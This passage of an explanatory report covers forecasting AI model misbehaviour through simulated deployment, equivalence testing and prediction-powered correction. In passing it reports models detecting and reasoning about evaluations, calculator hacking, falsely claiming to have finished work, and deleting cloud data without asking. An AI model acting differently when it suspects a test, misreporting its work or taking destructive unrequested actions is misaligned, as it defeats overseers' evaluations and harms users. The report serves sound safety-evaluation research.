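When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is a better sign of accuracy. But this is the easiest case, because the record of the original session is most helpful when the model does roughly what was done before. It is less helpful when a new model tries something different, which is when a forecast matters most.

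### Could the model tell?

Using real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, since they contain few of the clues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or a test. It classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1 per cent for simulated deployment. Many of the real conversations classed as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

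GPT-5.2 also reasoned, unprompted, about being evaluated. It did so in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from alignment tests, but in only 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of real use on this measure and the two others the researchers tried.

Some of the traditional tests were easy to beat, though, because they looked nothing like ordinary conversations. They included a school mathematics competition and coding tasks that required a file called solution.py. The comparison doesn't show how deployment simulation would compare with a test designed to be realistic.

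The result also looks weaker for agents. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6 per cent of Astra's runs and 2.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so Astra may mention tests more often than those models do, even in real use. Still, basing a simulation on real work doesn't guarantee that a new model will treat the simulation as real.

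Imperfect tools may partly explain why models suspect they are being tested. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* observed that models often say they might be in a test when a tool throws an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. This happens in real use too, so removing every error would make the simulation less faithful.

### Old public conversations

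Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. This tests a less faithful simulation, because the conversations are real but outdated and come from a different group of users than OpenAI's records.

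The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time. That is significantly better than guessing but a weak basis for choosing a model. For some categories, the grader normally reads the model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. When the grader couldn't read it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

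In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The rates measured on WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in real use, and 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking on WildChat was similar to its rate in real use, even though the conversations date from before any model was known to do it. A simulation built from conversations that are years out of date can therefore still reveal a new model's behaviour.

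The simulation did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for a group containing all six, though a few enormous errors or a different way of averaging may explain the discrepancy. The weakness itself is plausible because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting.

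Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained any misbehaviour. Eleven of these models had also been tested with Petri, the auditing tool that generates high-stakes situations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

Ordinary chat may therefore reveal something about how models behave under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as carelessness with facts largely determine both scores. If so, we could learn little from the agreement about rare, serious misbehaviour. They had no field data for the other companies' models, so the agreement is between two simulations.

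### Failures too rare to sample

Even a perfect simulation can't measure what doesn't happen in it. If a failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations, a sample of one million will contain 0.1 of them on average. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

so the developer will miss the failure about nine times out of ten. Finding none in a million shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. If the developer is lucky and finds one, the natural estimate is one in a million, which is ten times too high. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at all, the sample would need about 30 million conversations.

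After release, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Grader errors also make rare failures hard to measure. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure this rare, and people will have to check them all.

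Searches for new kinds of misbehaviour have a similar limit. Williams and colleagues found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If their search catches anything that appears at least ten times, as they assumed, this result rules out only new behaviours more common than roughly 3 in 100,000. There is also little evidence that the search works. It would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when they ran the search.

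One way to measure rare failures is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose that all the failures occur in one type of conversation, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the total, and that the model fails in 1 in 10,000 of those. A million conversations of this type would produce about 100 failures, and dividing the measured rate by 1,000 would give the correct overall rate, 1 in 10 million. But it is hard to know which type to choose. If a new model fails because it can do something that earlier models couldn't, the old records may not contain any conversations that would trigger the failure.

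### Later forecasts and other developers

OpenAI studied its own models with its own graders and private records, and it published only aggregate results, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. However, it reported the failed prediction and two corrections that counted against its method, which makes the study more credible.

OpenAI published forecasts when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It estimated, for example, that about 0.056 per cent of the model's replies would break the harassment policy before other safeguards intervened, but warned that such estimates were sometimes significantly biased. Three months later, in its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much since. When it reran GPT-5.5 on the model's own conversations, the simulated environment still typically put estimates off by a factor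 of 1.5.

Some evidence from inside OpenAI is encouraging. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation predicted a fall, with 34 such actions in 54,218 tasks compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown signs of suspecting a test. OpenAI published these figures on the day of release, before it could compare them with public use.

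Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists a related evaluation, which replays transcripts from Claude Code to test for destructive behaviour. But no other developer appears to have published forecasts from such a simulation together with the rates it later saw in real use. A proper replication would require a developer to register its forecasts before release, keep the simulation and grader unchanged, and report the outcome even if last year's rates predicted behaviour more accurately.

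## How can a small amount of field data check or correct a cheap simulation?

A researcher with a simulated result and some field data has to decide whether they are close enough. Many test for a difference and, if it isn't statistically significant, conclude that the simulation matches reality. Groeger and Murphy warned about this mistake, since a small study can miss a real difference. If the road authority recorded the speeds of only three cars at its painted bars, almost any simulator would pass this test.

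Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, point out that if a simulation is approved whenever a test finds no significant difference between it and the field data, a weaker test is more likely to approve it. Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is a common mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this conclusion on a non-significant result.

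### Testing whether two results are close enough

Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the simulation is wrong by an amount that matters, and requires evidence to reject it. No sample can show that a difference is exactly zero, so the researcher first chooses the largest difference that would not matter, known as the margin. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true difference is above the margin's lower limit and below its upper limit. If both are significant at the 5 per cent level, the results count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

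Suppose the road authority decides that its simulator is good enough if the bars' simulated effect on speed is within 3 km/h of their effect on the road. The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented figures. The difference is the fall in speed in the simulator minus the fall on the road.

| Difference (km/h) | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent? |
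|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No | Yes |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | −3.1 to 5.1 | No | No |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | Yes | No |

The simulator would pass the usual test in the first two rows and fail it in the third, although the third row has the best evidence that the simulator is accurate enough. In the second row, the authority has too little data to tell whether it is accurate enough.

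The margin should depend on how the result will be used, and the researcher should set it before seeing the data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100 mm scale for back pain. The smallest difference that matters on this scale is 9 mm, because patients begin to say they feel slightly better rather than the same at that point. The road authority could similarly work out how large an error would change its decision to paint the bars.

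Lakens suggests that researchers with no such basis for a margin use the smallest difference they have the resources to study. With 100 people in each group, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. This is practical, but the margin then depends on the researcher's resources, and an error that size might still matter a great deal.

Showing equivalence within a narrow margin requires a large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when there is no true difference, a researcher needs 70 people per group for a margin of half a standard deviation, 191 for 0.3 and 1,713 for 0.1. The groups of ten in the real and virtual lobbies were too small to show equivalence within any of these margins.

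These tests compare only averages. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* (2005) proposes a version that also checks individual predictions against individual observations.

### Correcting the error

A simulation that fails an equivalence test can still be useful if we can estimate its error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for doing this with predictions from machine learning, and it works for simulated results too. It needs simulated results for a large set of cases, plus a smaller set of paired cases with both a simulated and a field result. For an average or a rate, the formula is

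estimate = mean simulated result over the large set + mean of (field result − simulated result) over the paired cases

Suppose a company wants to know how often a new customer-service agent would fail with its customers. For a month, it sends 200 randomly chosen requests to the agent and leaves the other 10,000 to its staff. It then simulates all the requests, with a language model playing the customers. The agent fails in 30 per cent of the 10,000 simulated cases. The 200 paired cases come out like this:

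| | Failed with real customer | Succeeded with real customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 46 | 18 | 64 (32%) |
| Succeeded in simulation | 2 | 134 | 136 (68%) |
| Total | 48 (24%) | 152 (76%) | 200 |

In the 200 real cases, the simulation wrongly predicts 18 failures and misses 2, so the field failure rate minus the simulated rate is (2 − 18)/200, or −8 percentage points. The corrected failure rate is 30 − 8 = 22 per cent. This is lower than the 24 per cent in the real cases because those cases seem to have been slightly harder than average. The simulated agent failed in 32 per cent of them and 30 per cent of the rest.

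The standard error combines the uncertainty in the correction with the uncertainty in the simulated rate. Each paired difference is −1, 0 or 1, and their variance is 20/200 − 0.08², or 0.0936. The standard error is therefore

√(0.0936/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/10,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The 200 field cases alone would give √(0.24 × 0.76/200), or 3.0 points. The company would need about 370 field cases to reach 2.2 points without the simulation, so the 10,000 simulated cases are worth about 170 real ones. Simulating a million more would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired cases.

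The benefit depends on how well the simulation predicts which cases fail, not on how close its average is to the real one. If it had wrongly predicted 49 failures and missed 33, the simulated and real failure rates would still be 32 and 24 per cent, and the corrected rate would still be 22 per cent. But the simulated failures would be almost unrelated to the real ones, and the standard error of the corrected rate would be 4.5 points, so the company would do better to ignore the simulation.

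*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adding a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the predictions are:

estimate = field mean − λ × (simulated mean over the paired cases − simulated mean over the large set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the simulation. In the company's first set of results, the best λ is about 0.7, which gives an estimated failure rate of 22.6 per cent with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. In the second, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate returns to the 24 per cent from the field cases alone.

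### When the correction fails

Angelopoulos and colleagues' method doesn't assume that the predictions are accurate. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) explains that it does require the cases in both sets to be independent draws from the same population, and the predictor to be independent of the data used for the correction.

The company would break the first assumption if it gave the agent only simple requests from real customers. Suppose the simulation overstates failure by 2 points on simple requests and 14 on complicated ones, and that half of all requests are simple. The average error is 8 points, but the company would measure an error of only 2 points and report a failure rate of about 28 per cent instead of 22. The standard error would not reflect this mistake. If the company knew the true mix of requests and had tested the agent on some complicated ones, it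 could give those more weight.

Inventing the 10,000 requests would cause a similar problem. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies, notes that the method needs a large set of real observations missing only their outcomes. With invented requests, the company would subtract an error measured on one kind of request from a failure rate measured on another.

It would also go wrong if it adjusted the simulated customers to match the 200 paired cases and then measured the remaining error on the same cases, because the error would look smaller than it is. It could set some pairs aside for the final check, but that leaves fewer for each purpose. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) makes better use of scarce data by dividing the pairs into groups, training a model on all but one group, measuring its error on that group, and repeating this for each group.

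The 200 paired cases will probably contain no rare failures, so the correction can't account for them. The correction is also specific to this agent and these customers, so if the company replaced the model, it would need new pairs to check that the correction still held.

### Language models as survey respondents

Some researchers now use language models in place of people in surveys and experiments. They describe a person to the model, perhaps by age, gender and education, and ask how that person would respond. Others create a "digital twin" by giving the model a particular person's interview or earlier answers.

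*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who built simulated versions of 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulations predicted those people's answers to a major social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Results were more mixed when Cui and colleagues (2025) repeated a much larger set of 156 psychology and management experiments with language models as participants. According to Hullman and colleagues, the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

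The exact figures depend on the model. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant simulated result would be about as likely without a significant human result as with one. By the earlier odds calculation for two imperfect methods, it would then be almost no evidence. That may be too harsh, because some of the original experiments were probably too small to detect effects that exist. But language models also tend to exaggerate effects and to vary less in their answers than people do, and both make significant results more likely. For socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of effects reproduced fell from 77 to 42 per cent.

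Hullman and colleagues argue that a model's general resemblance to human data can't justify using it in place of people in a study meant to confirm a hypothesis. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they set out two conditions for doing so. The first is that the model wasn't trained on any of the scenarios the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise, it may do well on a famous experiment because the results were in its training data, then do badly on a new one. Few researchers check for this, and a review of 53 studies found only one that compared models' predictions with people's predictions on new scenarios.

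Manning and Horton avoided this condition for a limited set of scenarios. They listed every version of a game they wanted to study, varying details such as the number of players, and collected human answers for a random sample. They used part of the sample to choose the best instructions for the model and the rest to estimate its accuracy. Their estimate holds for the whole list even if the model has memorised some of the games, but not for games outside it.

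The second condition, which is harder to meet, is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Suppose that supporters of two political parties each donate £10 on average, and a model predicts £11 for one party and £9 for the other. If the parties have equal numbers of supporters, the model's average error is zero, but it has created a £2 difference between them. Egami and colleagues ran a computer demonstration with labels that were 90 per cent accurate, the same rate of agreement as in the company's 200 paired cases. The resulting estimate was off by roughly 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

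Researchers can detect this error only by comparing the simulation's averages with real data from both parties. More lifelike answers wouldn't fix it. Some researchers defend their simulations by showing that people can't tell the simulated answers from human ones, but that test would miss this error because £11 is as believable a donation as £10.

The alternative is calibration, in which researchers collect some human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones with a method such as prediction-powered inference. The real and simulated participants must represent the same population, unless the researcher can reweight them, and the model must not have trained on the answers used for the correction. Its training data can include descriptions of similar experiments, so this training requirement is easier to meet than the ban on training with any relevant scenario.

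So far, the gains have been small. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. For a simple average, a gain of that size would imply a correlation of only about 0.35 between the simulated and human answers. Hullman and colleagues also cite gains of up to 14 per cent in two large social surveys, using 100 human answers for the correction.

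Better models may help, but people don't always give the same answer to the same question, which limits how well anything can predict them. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the model's bias would do just as well with the human data alone. The answer is probably yes for an ordinary opinion survey, but a 13 per cent gain could justify the extra work in an expensive medical trial.

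Simulated respondents may be more useful for deciding which experiments to run with people. In four simulated social situations, such as bargaining over a mug, Manning and colleagues found that a language model predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects. The two it got wrong were among the smaller ones, which is a serious limitation because many effects in social science are small.

### Testing before there are field data

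A developer can't make this kind of correction for an unreleased AI model, because there is no field data on it yet. It could instead apply a safety margin based on how wrong the simulation was for earlier models. Suppose the real rate of some misbehaviour in its last five models was between 0.8 and 3 times the simulated rate. If the simulated rate for the new model is 10 per 100,000, the developer could plan for a real rate of 30 per 100,000, and release the model only if that rate would be acceptable.

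This margin offers less protection than it seems. If the new model's error is like a random draw from the same distribution as the other five, it has a one in six chance of being the largest. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the developer would need records from 19 earlier models. A single forecast can also be far less accurate than usual, as OpenAI's was for calculator hacking.

Several recent proposals set out what other evidence a developer should collect. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) suggest a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. Their checks include how closely the sandbox copies the real setting, how many relevant situations it covers, whether its records show what happened, and whether there is evidence that results transfer to reality.

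In one invented example, a robot passes a large set of simulated tests but then touches something unsafely in the real world. The simulation may have made the gripper too perfect or left out small delays in the control system. Running a million more tests in the same simulator would cover more situations but reveal neither fault. The developer would need to measure contact forces and delays on real equipment.

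Caban's rule of multiplying the losses is stricter than a weakest-link rule. In the earlier example it left 42 per cent, whereas a weakest-link rule would set the limit at 70 per cent, the lowest of the three figures. Neither rule comes from comparing simulations with field results, so they are better used as checklists than as formulas.

Caban also proposes requiring an intraclass correlation of at least 0.70 between an agent's success rates with simulated users and its success rates with real users. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls if the simulation adds 20 points to every score, so it is a better standard for absolute validity. However, a fixed threshold doesn't reflect how large an error is acceptable for a particular decision, whereas an equivalence margin would.

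The claim also has to match the test. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider two models that score 62 and 58 on a benchmark. If both ran inside the same agent software, the scores are evidence about which model works better in it. If each team built its own software, the scores compare whole systems, and the higher score may have nothing to do with the model. Anyone claiming that either result would hold under other conditions would have to choose a range of conditions in advance and test them. A developer that plans to release a model inside its own coding agent should therefore test it inside that agent.

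Releasing an agent in stages can eventually provide the missing field data. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends gradually increasing exposure to possible harm during testing and gathering evidence from several methods. A company could start with simulations, then let staff approve each of the agent's actions, and then give the agent a small random share of customers. This last stage would provide the paired cases needed to correct the simulation before the full release.

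### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes some of these ideas. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

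The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires the evaluations in a full risk assessment to have external validity. They must be "suitably calibrated for results to be used as a proxy" for behaviour outside the test. A provider may show this, for example, by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. None of the examples involves comparing test results with field data, and the definition sets no maximum error. A provider could list every difference between the test environment and real use without finding out whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

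The chapter also requires providers to match the expected conditions of use in their evaluations, for example by giving the model equivalent tools and software, and to minimise the risk that it deceives the evaluators. They must add a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their assessments, taking into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". After release, they must monitor the model, for instance through user feedback or logs that protect privacy. A provider that does all this will have both predictions and outcomes. It needs to compare them to judge the historical accuracy of its assessments, but the chapter doesn't specify how.

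For some of the most serious risks, providers will have few existing tests to use. Caban cites an analysis that sorted about 195,000 questions from public benchmarks by the capabilities that EU rules are concerned with. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these providers on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests covered independent evaluations and monitoring after release. A regulator would need data from both to check whether a provider's tests had predicted how its models behave.
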